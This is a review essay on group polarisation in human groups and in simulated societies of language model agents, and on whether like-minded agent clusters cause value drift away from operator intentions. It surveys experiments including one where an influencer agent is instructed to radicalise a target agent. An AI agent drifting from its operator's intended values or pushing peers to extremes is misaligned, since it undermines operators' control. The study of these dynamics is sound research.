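# Like-minded communities and value drift in language model agents

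## Group polarisation in people and the question it raises for language model agents

Group polarisation is the tendency of people who lean one way on a question to lean further that way after discussing it among themselves. Psychologists have studied it since the early 1960s. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, which brought the finding from psychology into law, calls it one of the most robust patterns in deliberating groups. A newer question is whether language model agents do the same, and whether this moves them away from what their owners wanted. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model that works over many steps, with instructions, a context and sometimes a lasting memory.

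Suppose an insurer runs forty agents that read claims and decide which to pay, which to query and which to pass to a human investigator. All forty are told to pay honest claims quickly and watch for fraud. Each agent posts notes on a shared board and reads the board before it opens the next claim. Nobody else posts there, including customers and agents assigned to represent them. Some of the early notes describe clever frauds, and later notes cite the early ones. After a month, do the agents query claims that they would have paid on the first day? If so, did sharing notes cause the change, or would a single agent working alone for a month have changed in the same way?

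### The human experiments

Research on group polarisation began with a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, Stoner (1961) put questions about risk to male graduate students of industrial management. In a typical question of this kind, an engineer with a secure job gets an offer from a young company with uncertain prospects, and the respondent gives the lowest probability of the company proving sound at which the engineer should accept. The students answered alone and then agreed on a unanimous answer in a group. Twelve of the thirteen groups, as Sunstein recounts, accepted worse odds than their median member had accepted alone. The students' private opinions also moved towards risk.

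Psychologists called this the risky shift, but the name soon proved too narrow because some questions reliably produced the opposite. Groups became more cautious than their members when they discussed whether to marry, or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. In general, groups moved further in the direction their members already leaned, and the shift was larger when the initial lean was stronger. In Stoner's own data, the largest shifts came on questions where the students had started well towards the risky end, while their answers moved little or not at all on questions where they had started near the middle.

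Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) showed that the effect was not specific to risk. They asked French students to rate statements on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3, first alone, then in a small group that had to agree on a rating, then alone again. *Group-Induced Extremization*, a review of ten such studies by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, gives the averages. In one experiment, on President de Gaulle, whom the students mildly approved of, the average rose from 0.90 before discussion to 1.18 after it. In another, on Americans, whom they mildly disapproved of, it fell from −0.61 to −1.09. The effect persisted in the individual ratings that followed the group discussion.

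These shifts are modest. Moving half a point on a seven-point scale does not make someone a fanatic, and "extreme" in this literature means only further from the midpoint of whatever scale the experimenter chose. Sunstein also notes that the term is defined by the scale and not by any normative standard. By this definition, a group that moves from mild to firm support for honest accounting has polarised too.

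An experiment by Myers and Bishop (1970) is a better test of like-minded groups. They sorted participants by racial attitude, then had groups of more prejudiced people and groups of less prejudiced people discuss race relations among themselves, with no obligation to agree. Lamm and colleagues report that, on a scale from −9 to +9, the more prejudiced groups moved from −1.10 to −3.01 and the less prejudiced groups from 2.94 to 3.41. Both became more extreme, but the more prejudiced groups moved about four times as far, and the gap between the two grew from about 4 points to nearly 6.5.

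In the best-known study outside the laboratory, *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had sixty-three Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives more conservative. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme after the discussion, and also more alike, which suggests that people were not just expressing stronger views in front of their neighbours. The sample was small, and people who have just argued with one another are not independent observations, so the study is persuasive mainly because it agrees with earlier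 laboratory work.

People might also drift merely because they are asked the same question twice. Several early experimenters tested this by questioning some participants a second time without any discussion in between, and Lamm and colleagues report that the repeated questioning had no effect. This control is easy to overlook in the human literature because it came out as expected, but it matters much more with agents.

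### Why discussion pushes a group outwards

Conformity alone does not explain group polarisation. If members simply gave way to one another, they would meet at the average of their starting positions, but the groups in these experiments ended up more extreme than that average. Psychologists have mostly focused on three other causes.

One explanation is the supply of arguments. Suppose four people advise Stoner's engineer, and all of them lean towards the new job. Each can think of three reasons to accept and one reason to refuse. They share two of the reasons to accept and the reason to refuse, but each adviser's third reason to accept is different. After they share their reasons, each adviser weighs six reasons to accept against one to refuse. The arguments were lopsided from the start, because people who lean one way have mostly collected reasons for leaning that way, and discussion gave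 everyone the full set. Sunstein stresses that this sort of shift is perfectly rational for each person who makes it.

On this account, how far opinions shift in a discussion should depend on whether anybody hears something new. This fits experiments with groups drawn from two opposed sides. Their members' views converged most on obscure matters of fact, such as how far below sea level the town of Sodom is, and least on questions like capital punishment, where everyone had already heard the arguments for both sides.

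The comparison account can explain polarisation without any exchange of arguments. Most people want their group to think well of them, and they want to think well of themselves. Someone who sees himself as daring wants to be at least as daring as the others, but he cannot know how daring they are until they reveal their positions. Those who then find themselves below the average move up, which raises the average. In support, Sunstein cites an experiment in which participants saw one another's positions but did not discuss them. They still shifted towards risk, about half as far as participants who talked. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of comparison, because other people's positions are also information. If three sensible colleagues would take the job at worse odds than I would, perhaps they know something I don't, and I may move for that reason rather than to save face.

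Both accounts make the same prediction for like-minded groups, but they make opposite predictions for groups split evenly between two opposed camps. If members compare themselves with their own side, the camps should move apart. If arguments persuade them, the camps should move closer together, because each hears reasons it had lacked. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates in such groups. The camps moved much closer together, and the ordinary polarisation effect also appeared but was small by comparison. This strongly supports the argument account but does not rule out social comparison. An experiment by Cason and Mui (1997) on whether people will give up money for the sake of fairness found evidence for social influence and none for persuasive arguments.

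The remaining cause is group identity. People adjust their views towards those of the member they see as typical, who need not hold the average view. On one version of the theory, the most typical member is whoever differs least from the group and most from its rivals. When people have a rival group in mind, that member can be more extreme than the group's average, so members become more extreme by conforming. Most of the evidence on identity concerns what makes shifts larger or smaller. A sense of shared identity enlarges the shift, and introducing a rival group enlarges it further. Believing that the other participants do not really belong to one's own group reduces the shift and sometimes removes it. Sunstein thinks the theory fits best where participants can easily tell who belongs to the group and who does not.

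Two other factors make polarisation worse. People with extreme views tend to hold them more confidently, which makes them more persuasive. Members who dislike where a group is heading may also leave, and the group then loses the arguments that would have slowed its shift.

### Groups that do not polarise

The standing counterexample is the deliberative opinion poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, in which ordinary people of differing views meet to deliberate on public issues. These groups do not systematically polarise. Sunstein attributes this to the setting, in which participants get materials with competing claims of fact and value on each issue. That seems likely, but the polls differ from the Boulder groups in two ways, since the participants are diverse and the arguments are balanced by design. We cannot tell from the polls alone which difference accounts for the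 lack of polarisation.

*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025), a study of a tool that brings missing viewpoints into a citizens' assembly, cites recent work in which homogeneous groups moderated their views when the discussion had the right structure. If that finding holds up, like-minded people can talk without becoming more extreme, so long as something supplies the arguments they would not have raised themselves.

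A group may also fail to polarise because the people who defend the majority's view defend it badly, or because one dissenter is unusually convincing. Groups that care about their public credibility sometimes moderate their positions. When a question has a correct answer and a member knows it, the group usually moves towards that answer. Views based on a lot of prior thought hardly change. Groups usually polarise when their members lean towards a view without being settled on it, share that lean with each other, and hear little from outside. The insurer's forty agents seem to meet the last two conditions, but it is harder to say whether a language model has leans or settled convictions.

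### What an agent is and where its values could reside

The insurer in the example is the operator, meaning the person or company that deploys an agent and sets its instructions. The developer, usually a different company, trains the underlying model and sets rules that operators must follow. Operator-intended values are the priorities and limits that the operator, within those rules, wants the agent to act on. For the insurer, these would include speed with honest claims, suspicion of dishonest ones, and some sense of how much of one to give up for the other.

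It makes sense to ask which part of an agent holds such priorities, though it makes little sense to ask this about a person. An agent has four parts that could hold them, and a conversation with other agents affects each part very differently.

The deepest is the model's weights, the numbers that training set. They contain any general dispositions the developer instilled and the model prior, which is the position a model tends towards on a topic because of its training, regardless of any stance anyone assigns it. All agents that run on the same model have the same weights. Conversations don't change the weights in ordinary use unless somebody trains the model again, perhaps on records of those conversations.

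The operator's instructions come next. The agent receives them at the start of its work, and other agents cannot normally edit them, but they can affect how the agent interprets them. For example, "Watch for fraud" can be read narrowly or broadly, and an agent that has just read thirty notes about staged car accidents may read it more broadly than one that has read none.

The agent's context is everything the model can read when it produces its next step: the instructions, the documents, its own earlier output and the messages from its peers, so a discussion enters the context directly. The contents are lost when the session ends unless the agent has saved them to memory, a store of notes or files that it reads again in later sessions. The insurer's board is a memory of this kind, shared by forty agents.

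Value drift is a lasting departure of an agent's conduct or judgements from the values its operator intended, arising during use. An agent that becomes harsher during an afternoon's discussion but starts fresh the next morning has not drifted in this sense. Discussion among agents can cause value drift only if its effects persist, which without retraining requires a very long session, a memory or a shared record.

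Drift and polarisation can also each occur without the other. Agents whose operator wants firm refusals on some matter could drift by becoming more moderate, and agents could polarise towards a position that the operator would welcome. Many experiments give each agent a persona, a character described in the prompt for it to play, so a change in what the character says need not be a change in anything the developer trained or the operator intended. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) uses "alignment drift" to mean that an agent loses the stance its persona assigned to it during discussion, which is narrower than value drift.

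A like-minded cluster is a set of agents that hold similar views and exchange messages mostly with one another. An operator can create one unintentionally by giving many agents the same brief and a common channel. Clusters can also form by themselves through homophily, the tendency of similar agents to connect with or attend to one another. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues measure homophily by letting each agent name the peers it takes seriously. They compute the average distance between the agent's opinion and those of the peers it dropped, then subtract the average distance to the peers it kept. A positive result means that agents tended to keep the peers whose opinions were closer to their own.

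Forty copies of one model with the same brief are like-minded in a stronger sense than the citizens of Boulder were, but the argument account gives some reason to doubt that they must polarise more. On that account, discussion moved the engineer's advisers only to the extent that each had reasons the others lacked. Copies of a model may have few such reasons to share, apart from what each has read in its own files.

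### Group polarisation and division

Outside psychology, "polarisation" usually means that a population has split into hostile camps, here called "division". Sunstein concedes that the psychologists' use of the term is misleading, because the members of a polarising group move in the same direction and their differences usually shrink. Brauer et al. (1995) make a related distinction between polarisation through discussion with people of similar opinion and polarisation through conflict between groups.

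The invented opinions below, on a scale from −5 to +5, show how the two events differ. They also include a case that resembles group polarisation but is not quite the same. Dispersion is the standard deviation of the opinions, roughly how far a typical opinion lies from the average.

| What happens | Opinions before | Opinions after | Mean | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group polarisation | +1, +1, +2, +3 | +2, +2, +3, +3 | 1.75 → 2.50 | 0.83 → 0.50 |
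| Division | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −3, −3, +3, +3 | 0 → 0 | 1.00 → 3.00 |
| A minority joins the majority | −2, +1, +2, +5 | 0, +1, +2, +5 | 1.50 → 2.00 | 2.50 → 1.87 |

Researchers need to measure both the mean and the dispersion, because polarisation looks like growing agreement if they measure only dispersion, which in a way it is, and division does not show up in the mean at all.

Group polarisation can divide a population when clusters within it polarise in opposite directions, as happened in Colorado. In a working paper with the same title as the later article, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006) reported that discussion inside each city had significantly widened the distance between the cities' views. But a population can also divide because open quarrels drive camps apart, without any discussion among like-minded people. Writing about agents often confuses group polarisation with the division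 of a population. A survey of agent security, *LLM agents security duality* (2026), defines group polarisation as interaction that carries a group's views to extremes, but then cites simulations in which thousands of agents preferred partners with similar stances and so split into like-minded clusters. Splitting into clusters is not the same as moving to extremes, though it may well lead to that.

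The last row of the table is the worked example of Lamm and colleagues, with the members in a different order. Three members do not move, and the fourth, who began on the other side, moves to the midpoint. The group's mean becomes more extreme although no single member does, and the members' average distance from the midpoint falls from 2.5 to 2.0. Lamm and colleagues suspect that much of the early evidence has this form, because groups in those experiments often had a majority on one side and one or two dissenters on the other. This cannot fully explain polarisation in like-minded clusters, which have no minority to convert, and Lamm and colleagues expected one-sided groups to become more extreme as well, through the arguments that members hear. In studies of agents, a shift in a group's mean is therefore hard to interpret without checking how each member moved.

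### Four outcomes for a cluster of agents

After a cluster of like-minded agents has worked without intervention for a while, there are broadly four possibilities for where its members' views end up.

- Further extremity. The agents move outwards in the direction they already leaned, as people did in Colorado. The insurer's agents, somewhat suspicious to begin with, end up querying claims that they would once have paid.
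- Preserved difference. The agents stay where they were. If the insurer also runs a customer-care team with a gentler brief, the two teams still disagree after a month, by about as much as at the start. The clusters have protected their views from outside influence but have not sharpened them. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, a simulation study described below, some societies of agents behave like this.
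- Convergence. The agents move towards one another's positions. Inside a cluster this means that the outliers come in and the average stays put, and between clusters that are in contact it means that the gap closes.
- A pull towards the model prior. The agents slide towards the position that the underlying model favours, whatever their brief and whatever their peers write. If the model has a trained habit of giving people the benefit of the doubt, the suspicious team and the gentle team both become gentler.

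There is already some evidence for each of these outcomes. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) finds that societies of highly agreeable agents converge, while societies of highly neurotic ones stay split into two stable camps throughout the simulation. When *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) recreated the Moscovici and Zavalloni procedure with agents, the average shift was −0.09 on the seven-point scale, effectively zero, and most members ended near the group's initial average. In one experiment by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues on electric car subsidies, the supporters in a population of gpt-4.1 agents moved from +0.67 to +0.91 on a scale that ends at +1.

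That last figure may reflect group polarisation, but a pull towards the model prior would look the same whenever the prior lies on the side to which the cluster already leans. The two effects would differ in a cluster that starts on the opposite side from the prior. Group polarisation would move that cluster further from the prior, while a pull towards the prior would bring it back. The insurer could test this by giving a second set of agents a brief that leans towards leniency and observing which way they move.

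The other safeguard is a run without discussion, which the early psychologists also used. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues surveyed agents repeatedly without showing them any statements from peers. People who answered the same questions twice without a discussion had kept their positions, but the agents' positions shifted. Both populations started from a mixed panel with a dispersion of 0.47, which fell to 0.14 among claude-opus-5 agents and rose to 0.60 among gpt-4.1 agents.

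## The view that like-minded clusters push agents to extremes

On this view, agents in like-minded company become more extreme, as the citizens of Boulder and Colorado Springs did, even if no agent is malicious and no model is faulty. An agent takes its peers' messages into account, as an operator wants it to do on a team. If most of those peers share its opinion and some hold it more strongly, the agent's own opinion becomes stronger. Its next message then exposes readers to a slightly stronger opinion than before.

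### A hundred agents and a tilted choice of partners

*Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024) first tested this view on language models. Its models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are several generations old, but its design still shows most clearly how the effect is supposed to arise. Ohagi had 100 agents debate whether AI should have human rights, or whether a student with a master's degree should go on to a doctorate or find a job. Each agent had a name, one of five stances from −2 to +2, and a reason of about fifty words. Twenty agents started at each stance. In every turn, each agent drew five partners, read their stances and reasons next to its own, and wrote down the stance and reason it held after the discussion. A run lasted ten turns, and Ohagi ran each setting three times.

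Much depends on how an agent drew its partners. For an agent whose stance $s_i$ is above zero, a possible partner with stance $s_j$ has the weight

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (s_j - s_i)}}$$

Agents below zero follow the same rule with the signs reversed, and neutral agents prefer other neutrals. The number α sets the strength of the echo chamber, and at α = 0 every partner has the same weight. Ohagi compared a weak chamber (α = 0.5) with a strong one (α = 1.0). For an agent at +1 that faces equal numbers of partners at each stance, the rule gives the following results.

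| Partner's stance | Weight, α = 1.0 | Share of partners | Weight, α = 0.5 | Share of partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.73 | 44% | 0.62 | 32% |
| +1 | 0.50 | 30% | 0.50 | 26% |
| 0 | 0.27 | 16% | 0.38 | 19% |
| −1 | 0.12 | 7% | 0.27 | 14% |
| −2 | 0.05 | 3% | 0.18 | 9% |
| Average partner | +1.05 | | +0.57 | |

An agent at +1 draws partners at +2 more often than partners at +1, which goes beyond homophily. If it only preferred peers close to it, it would treat 0 and +2 alike, since both are one step away. Its average partner would then be no more extreme than +1, and usually slightly less, because the scale has more room below +1 than above. Ohagi considered a rule of that kind, taken from an earlier mathematical model, but rejected it partly because the aim was an environment in which an agent hears only what reinforces its belief. The strong chamber is therefore closer to a feed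 that shows each reader the most committed posts from their own side. The insurer's board would work like this if the agents sorted its notes by how alarming they were.

In the strong chamber, the GPT-4 agents debating AI rights in English moved to the two ends of the scale, with an average of 55 ending at "must not give" and 45 at "must give". In the weak chamber, 99 of the 100 ended at "must not give". When the agents debated in Japanese, the strong chamber produced almost the same split, 57 to 43.

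There were exceptions. On the doctorate question, GPT-4 agents debating in English split between the extremes even in the weak chamber. In Japanese, every run on that question ended with all 100 agents neutral, regardless of the model. GPT-3.5 agents never split between the two extremes.

Ohagi's explanation is that the models are good at following a prompt that contains both their own opinion and other people's. A regression of each agent's new stance on its old stance and its partners' average gave weights of 0.72 and 0.53 for GPT-4 in English, so both mattered. Because Ohagi standardised the data first, the weights compare the two influences but cannot show whether agents overshot their partners. Agents also merged separate arguments about jobs, social order and ethics into a single compound reason, much as the advisers of Stoner's engineer would have pooled theirs.

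The best evidence for the view comes from a variation that Ohagi treats mainly as a security concern. In it, 60 agents started at "better to give" and ten at each of the other four stances, so the population leaned towards AI rights by half a point on average. In the weak chamber, all the GPT-4 agents ended at "absolutely must give". The average had moved from half a point to the full two points in the direction the group already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. The 60 mild supporters became more extreme themselves, so the shift was more than a minority joining the majority. A fixed preference on AI rights cannot explain the result either, because agents using the same model had settled on the opposite side from a balanced start.

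The partner rule makes this result more striking. With that starting mix, about four in five of a mild supporter's first partners were on its own side, but their average stance was only about 0.8 points in favour, slightly milder than the supporter's own. An agent that averaged what it heard would have moved towards neutral.

### Extremity and division in the same runs

Agents can grow more extreme inside an echo chamber without the chamber being the cause. To check, one needs a measure of extremity that ignores which side an agent is on. Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents*, use a simple one, the average distance of the agents' stances from neutral:

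$$P = \sum_{s=-2}^{+2} |s| \, p(s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the fraction of agents at stance $s$. The index is 0 when every agent is neutral and 2 when every agent is at one of the two extremes. Ohagi's agents started evenly spread over the five stances, which gives an index of 1.20. The table below shows the index for the average final counts in English.

| Model and question | Weak chamber | P | Strong chamber | P |
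|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AI rights | Nearly all at one extreme | 1.99 | Split between both extremes | 2.00 |
| GPT-4, doctorate | Mostly split between both extremes | 1.85 | Mostly split between both extremes | 1.75 |
| GPT-3.5, AI rights | All mildly opposed | 1.00 | Mild opponents and mild supporters | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5, doctorate | All for the doctorate, mostly mildly | 1.34 | 85 firmly for the doctorate, 11 for a job | 1.84 |

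GPT-4 agents' stances were barely more extreme in the strong chamber than in the weak one. On AI rights, the agents gathered at one extreme in the weak chamber and split between two extremes in the strong one. GPT-3.5 agents became milder on AI rights in both chambers, and their stances were clearly more extreme in the stronger chamber only on the doctorate question. Ohagi also tried values of α at and around zero, where agents mix almost freely, and found no significant difference from the weak chamber.

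So the GPT-4 agents became extreme whether or not they were grouped with like-minded agents, and the grouping affected only whether they moved to the same extreme or split into two camps. The discussion may have made them extreme, or the model may tend to give a more extreme answer each time it responds. A control without discussion would distinguish between these explanations.

In Lin and colleagues' own experiment, a handful of agents with fixed personas took turns posting on a forum for five rounds, on questions such as whether governments should adopt strict environmental policies. Every agent read every post, so there were no clusters. The researchers ran each setting 25 times. Small and mid-sized open models, of roughly 7 to 72 billion parameters, moved further from neutral than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 2.0, mostly by drifting towards support. Among agents running on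 models trained for reasoning, a faction remained strongly opposed to the proposal.

Lin and colleagues also counted how often agents moved towards the majority when they had a chance to change their stance. GPT-4o did so 19.45% of the time and o1-mini, a reasoning model, 3.13%. The paper's example of the index rising from 0.83 to 1.53 is hypothetical, and the 0.83 should be 1.0. Some models, then, become more extreme in open discussion with every agent present. This supports the claim that discussion makes agents more extreme, but it isn't evidence about the effect of like-minded company.

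### Networks with fixed links

In *Decoding Echo Chambers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) placed 50 GPT-4o-mini agents on small-world networks (tight groups with short paths between them), scale-free networks (where a few hubs have most of the links) and random graphs. Each agent had a persona and a memory of past conversations. On each of 30 simulated days, it heard from neighbours whose opinions were within two points of its own on a scale from −2 to +2, then reconsidered its opinion.

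This filter is loose. A neutral agent could hear all its neighbours, and only an agent at the very end of the scale was cut off from everyone on the other side.

| Change over 30 days | Small-world | Scale-free | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of opinions | +0.584 | +0.584 | +0.936 |
| Correlation with neighbours' opinions | +0.400 | +0.670 | +0.486 |
| Disagreement between neighbours | −0.185 | −0.471 | +0.164 |

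Agents' opinions grew closer to their neighbours', while opinions across the population spread out. On the same networks, Wang and colleagues ran two standard mathematical models in which agents move by formula towards the opinions they hear. In those models the variance in opinions mostly fell or barely changed, with one moderate rise on the scale-free network. Holders of the view can fairly say that exchanging arguments in words has an effect that averaging opinions does not. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent began with a fairly balanced opinion on euthanasia and moved to moderate rejection by day 3 and strong rejection by day 8, after its contacts had stressed the value of life.

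The figures fit less well with the idea that clusters drive the process. If like-minded neighbours were the main force pushing agents to extremes, variance should have risen most where neighbours were most alike. Instead, it rose most on the random graph, where neighbours disagreed more at the end than at the start and where Wang and colleagues see no large echo chambers. The echo-chamber effect also persisted when they removed the filter.

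### Agents that choose their own company

In the largest of these simulations, the agents built the network themselves. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents discuss party allegiance, gun control and an abortion ban, and also ran one population of 2,000. Each agent began with a handful of contacts, an opinion on a five-point scale from left to right, and no other biography. In each round, it looked at a contact's opinion and reasons and decided whether it would enjoy talking further. If it declined, it met a random new agent. It then wrote a message to persuade the other agent, read the messages from its own contacts, and chose its opinion again.

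Neutral agents made up 40% of the population at the start. Their share fell to 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control, and the other agents formed a left camp and a right camp. Although nobody had instructed the agents to prefer their own side, the share of contacts within a camp grew by 157% to 383%, reaching 48.5% to 88.3% of all contacts.

Piao and colleagues also found that, on all three issues, agents became significantly more extreme when their same-side contacts were more radical than they were. When the researchers replaced the network the agents had built with a random or static one, a single camp came to dominate the population. In Ohagi's AI rights debate, agents who mixed had likewise ended in one camp, whereas those who sorted themselves ended in two.

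Breaking up the clusters later did much less. Piao and colleagues let a population settle for 35 rounds and then intervened for five. Letting agents hear only moderate opponents changed opinions by about 2%. Prompting agents to be open-minded lowered the average distance from neutral by 11.8%, and messages from a neutral influencer lowered it by 8.8%. Both did better than random mixing. Who agents talk to may matter much more while opinions are forming than after they have hardened, though five rounds is a short trial.

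The prompt's wording may also explain why the middle collapsed. On party allegiance, the neutral answer was that the agent did "not have a tendency", and the prompt asked whether it had been "persuaded to decide your tendency". That wording encourages an agent to pick a side. Some agents did so with little encouragement. One neutral agent, asked to explain its neutrality, said it strongly supported the Democratic Party.

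Piao and colleagues treated such slips as inconsistency and made the agents check their own output and try again. Two camps still formed, but they were now roughly equal in size, whereas the left had previously been larger. The division therefore does not depend on the model's political lean, but the question may partly explain why the agents moved away from neutrality.

A more recent experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of sorting. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, gave 50 agents starting opinions taken from Reddit comments on gun control or abortion. After every round, each agent linked to the five peers whose stated opinions were closest to its own starting opinion. Some populations ran entirely on Phi-4, a mid-sized open model, some contained only numerical agents, and some mixed the two. A formula set each numerical agent's opinion between its neighbours'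 opinions and its own starting opinion.

Across 540 runs, echo chambers formed in every mix and from every starting network, because the rewiring rule produces them. Yet opinions varied less at the end in the language model populations than in the numerical ones. The language model agents had also moved further from their starting opinions, mostly towards one another. Jiang and colleagues calculate a "social cost" by adding agents' disagreement with their neighbours to their distance from their own starting opinions. That distance made up 43.6% of the cost among language model agents and 16.1% among numerical ones, and in absolute terms it was about 13 times larger among the language model agents.

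The different rules for choosing partners may explain why this result differs from Ohagi's. Choosing the nearest peers generally gives an agent neighbours on both sides of its opinion, who pull it towards the middle of its cluster, whereas Ohagi's rule keeps giving it neighbours whose opinions are further out. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments also used different models and topics. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that grouping similar agents is enough to push them to extremes, as does other evidence that agents without special instructions tend to converge.

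Distrust could push agents toward more extreme views, which similarity alone does not do. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory in which an agent comes to trust those who agree with it and moves away from opinions it hears from sources it distrusts. In simulations, populations of simple learners that follow these rules split into two camps from a random start.

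To see whether a language model updates similarly, Caticha and colleagues showed it six records in a fictional archive and asked which of two invented entities they favoured. They measured how much contrary evidence it would take to reverse the model's answer, before and after it saw the conclusion of another analyst whose past accuracy it knew. The answer shifted in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements. A separate test of trust matched the theory in 86.0% of 712 measurements. The tests covered only single steps by one model. The two camps appeared only among the simulated learners, so they remain a prediction for populations of language model agents.

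### Reinforcing a belief that an agent already holds

If like-minded clusters push agents to extremes, an agent should yield more easily to pressure in the direction it already leans. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, using conversations between a target agent and an influencer agent. Both ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The target played one of 3,309 personas, each based on one respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey.

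The influencer first identified a belief that mattered to the target, and the target chose a second, unimportant belief from a list. Over 30 turns, the influencer then either reinforced the important belief or promoted the unimportant one. In matched control conversations, it discussed the same belief neutrally.

Every five turns the target answered questions on six measures: how important the belief was, how much more warmly it felt towards supporters than opponents, how much money and time it would commit, and whether it would accept violent protest or go to war. Seckin and colleagues kept these answers out of the conversation, so that they could not influence what followed. They then compared the two kinds of pressure after subtracting each one's control:

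$$\Delta = (R_{\text{push}} - R_{\text{control}}) - (P_{\text{push}} - P_{\text{control}})$$

In this formula, $R$ stands for reinforcing the important belief and $P$ for promoting the unimportant one. Both kinds of pressure made targets more extreme than their controls. The difference Δ was positive on all six measures and grew as the conversations went on. The ordering was the same in two other open models. The influencers tried various emotional and social approaches, which all had a stronger effect than the control, though none was strongest on every measure.

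When the influencer reinforced one belief, the target's answers on a related belief also rose, while its answers on the unimportant belief stayed low. Seckin and colleagues take this as a sign that the beliefs form a connected structure and that the numbers were not just rising across the board. The result does rule out a general rise, but the target could still have been playing a character who had become fervent, since such a character would be fervent about related matters too. Many of the beliefs were also tame, such as that time outdoors is good for body and mind, and it is hard to take a stated readiness to go to war over that as a conviction.

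The larger limitation is that Seckin and colleagues told the influencer to radicalise its target, whereas the insurer's agents have no such instruction. The control conversations are closer to ordinary teamwork, and in those the target's answers about its important belief changed comparatively little over all 30 turns. The experiment supports one step of the argument, that agents are easier to push in the direction they already lean. It provides no evidence that discussing an agent's belief at length is enough to shift it.

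### Small changes in setup

The main criticism of this line of work is that the results of simulated societies can depend on details that researchers choose without much thought. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) support this criticism in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, though their evidence comes from a game rather than a debate. Their agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Rewriting a persona from plain prose into a descriptive bullet list with the same meaning cut cooperation between gpt-5.2 agents by 76 percentage points. The difference was about as large for claude-haiku-4-5, about 36 points for gemini-2.5-flash and about 1 point for deepseek-v3.2.

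In their second test, Ye and colleagues simulated an echo chamber in which 100 agents with differing views on AI regulation posted and replied for 15 rounds. They kept every agent's stance fixed, so the test measures who interacts with whom and cannot show agents becoming more extreme. A modest increase in the homophily of the starting network raised the share of same-side interaction from 46% to 54%. Lengthening the feed from five posts to ten raised that share to 57%. How much agents remembered and how often they were active made no significant difference.

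Ye and colleagues do not count every such change as a sign of fragility. A result that holds only in some networks has a narrower scope but may still be sound, because who knows whom is a real feature of a society. A result that changes with the layout of a prompt is more doubtful.

By that standard, the division into two camps holds up best. Piao and colleagues found it again with GPT-4o, ChatGLM and Llama-3, at different sampling temperatures, with other starting networks and opinions, and on immigration and the flat Earth theory. The division depends on the network, which limits its scope as expected if the view is correct. The most useful further check would be to reword the opinion question, because the original wording puts pressure on neutral agents.

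Ohagi's split on AI rights was also somewhat robust. It varied little across the three trials, appeared in two languages, and changed little when agents heard from one or ten partners instead of five. Other results were more sensitive to the setup. Asking the doctorate question in Japanese turned a split into unanimous neutrality, and a short persona telling agents they were stubborn kept nearly all of them at their starting positions, although adding that persona is not a small change.

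In Seckin and colleagues' study, reinforcement still ranked above promotion when they changed the model and when they excluded answers in which the target dropped its persona to say it was a neutral AI. Their measure of willingness to go to war was less robust, since a different phrasing of the question gave different results. Wang and colleagues found rising variance on all three networks, but they used only one small model. Lin and colleagues' results differ so much between models that they are best read as findings about those particular models.

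The evidence that like-minded company alone makes agents more extreme is weaker. It comes largely from Ohagi's run with the 60 mild supporters, who moved to the end of the scale among partners slightly milder than themselves. Repeating that run with a current model, alongside a control population that answers the same question ten times without hearing anyone, would test the claim better than another run with a large network.

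## The view that clusters preserve differences without sharpening them

On a more modest view, agents in a like-minded cluster hear mostly their own side, so they miss the messages that would have moved them towards the other side. A disagreement that open discussion would have narrowed stays as wide as it was, but nothing inside the cluster makes anyone's views more extreme. On this view, separate boards would keep the insurer's fraud and customer-care teams about as far apart as they began.

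The view rests on the assumption that an agent moves part of the way towards the opinions it hears, and never past them. Mathematicians and sociologists worked out the consequences of this assumption decades before anyone could test it on language models.

### Opinion averaging

The simplest version is the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Every agent holds an opinion, here a number from 0 to 100. In each round it replaces that number with a weighted average of the group's opinions, its own included:

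$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s opinion in round $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. Each agent's weights are zero or more and add up to 1.

In simple opinion models, everyone in a connected network normally ends up with the same opinion, but real communities are connected and still disagree. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, give this persistent disagreement as a reason for building richer models.

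Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, let outside conditions, such as a person's circumstances, keep acting on opinions throughout the discussion. In the usual form of their model, each agent keeps some weight on the opinion it started with:

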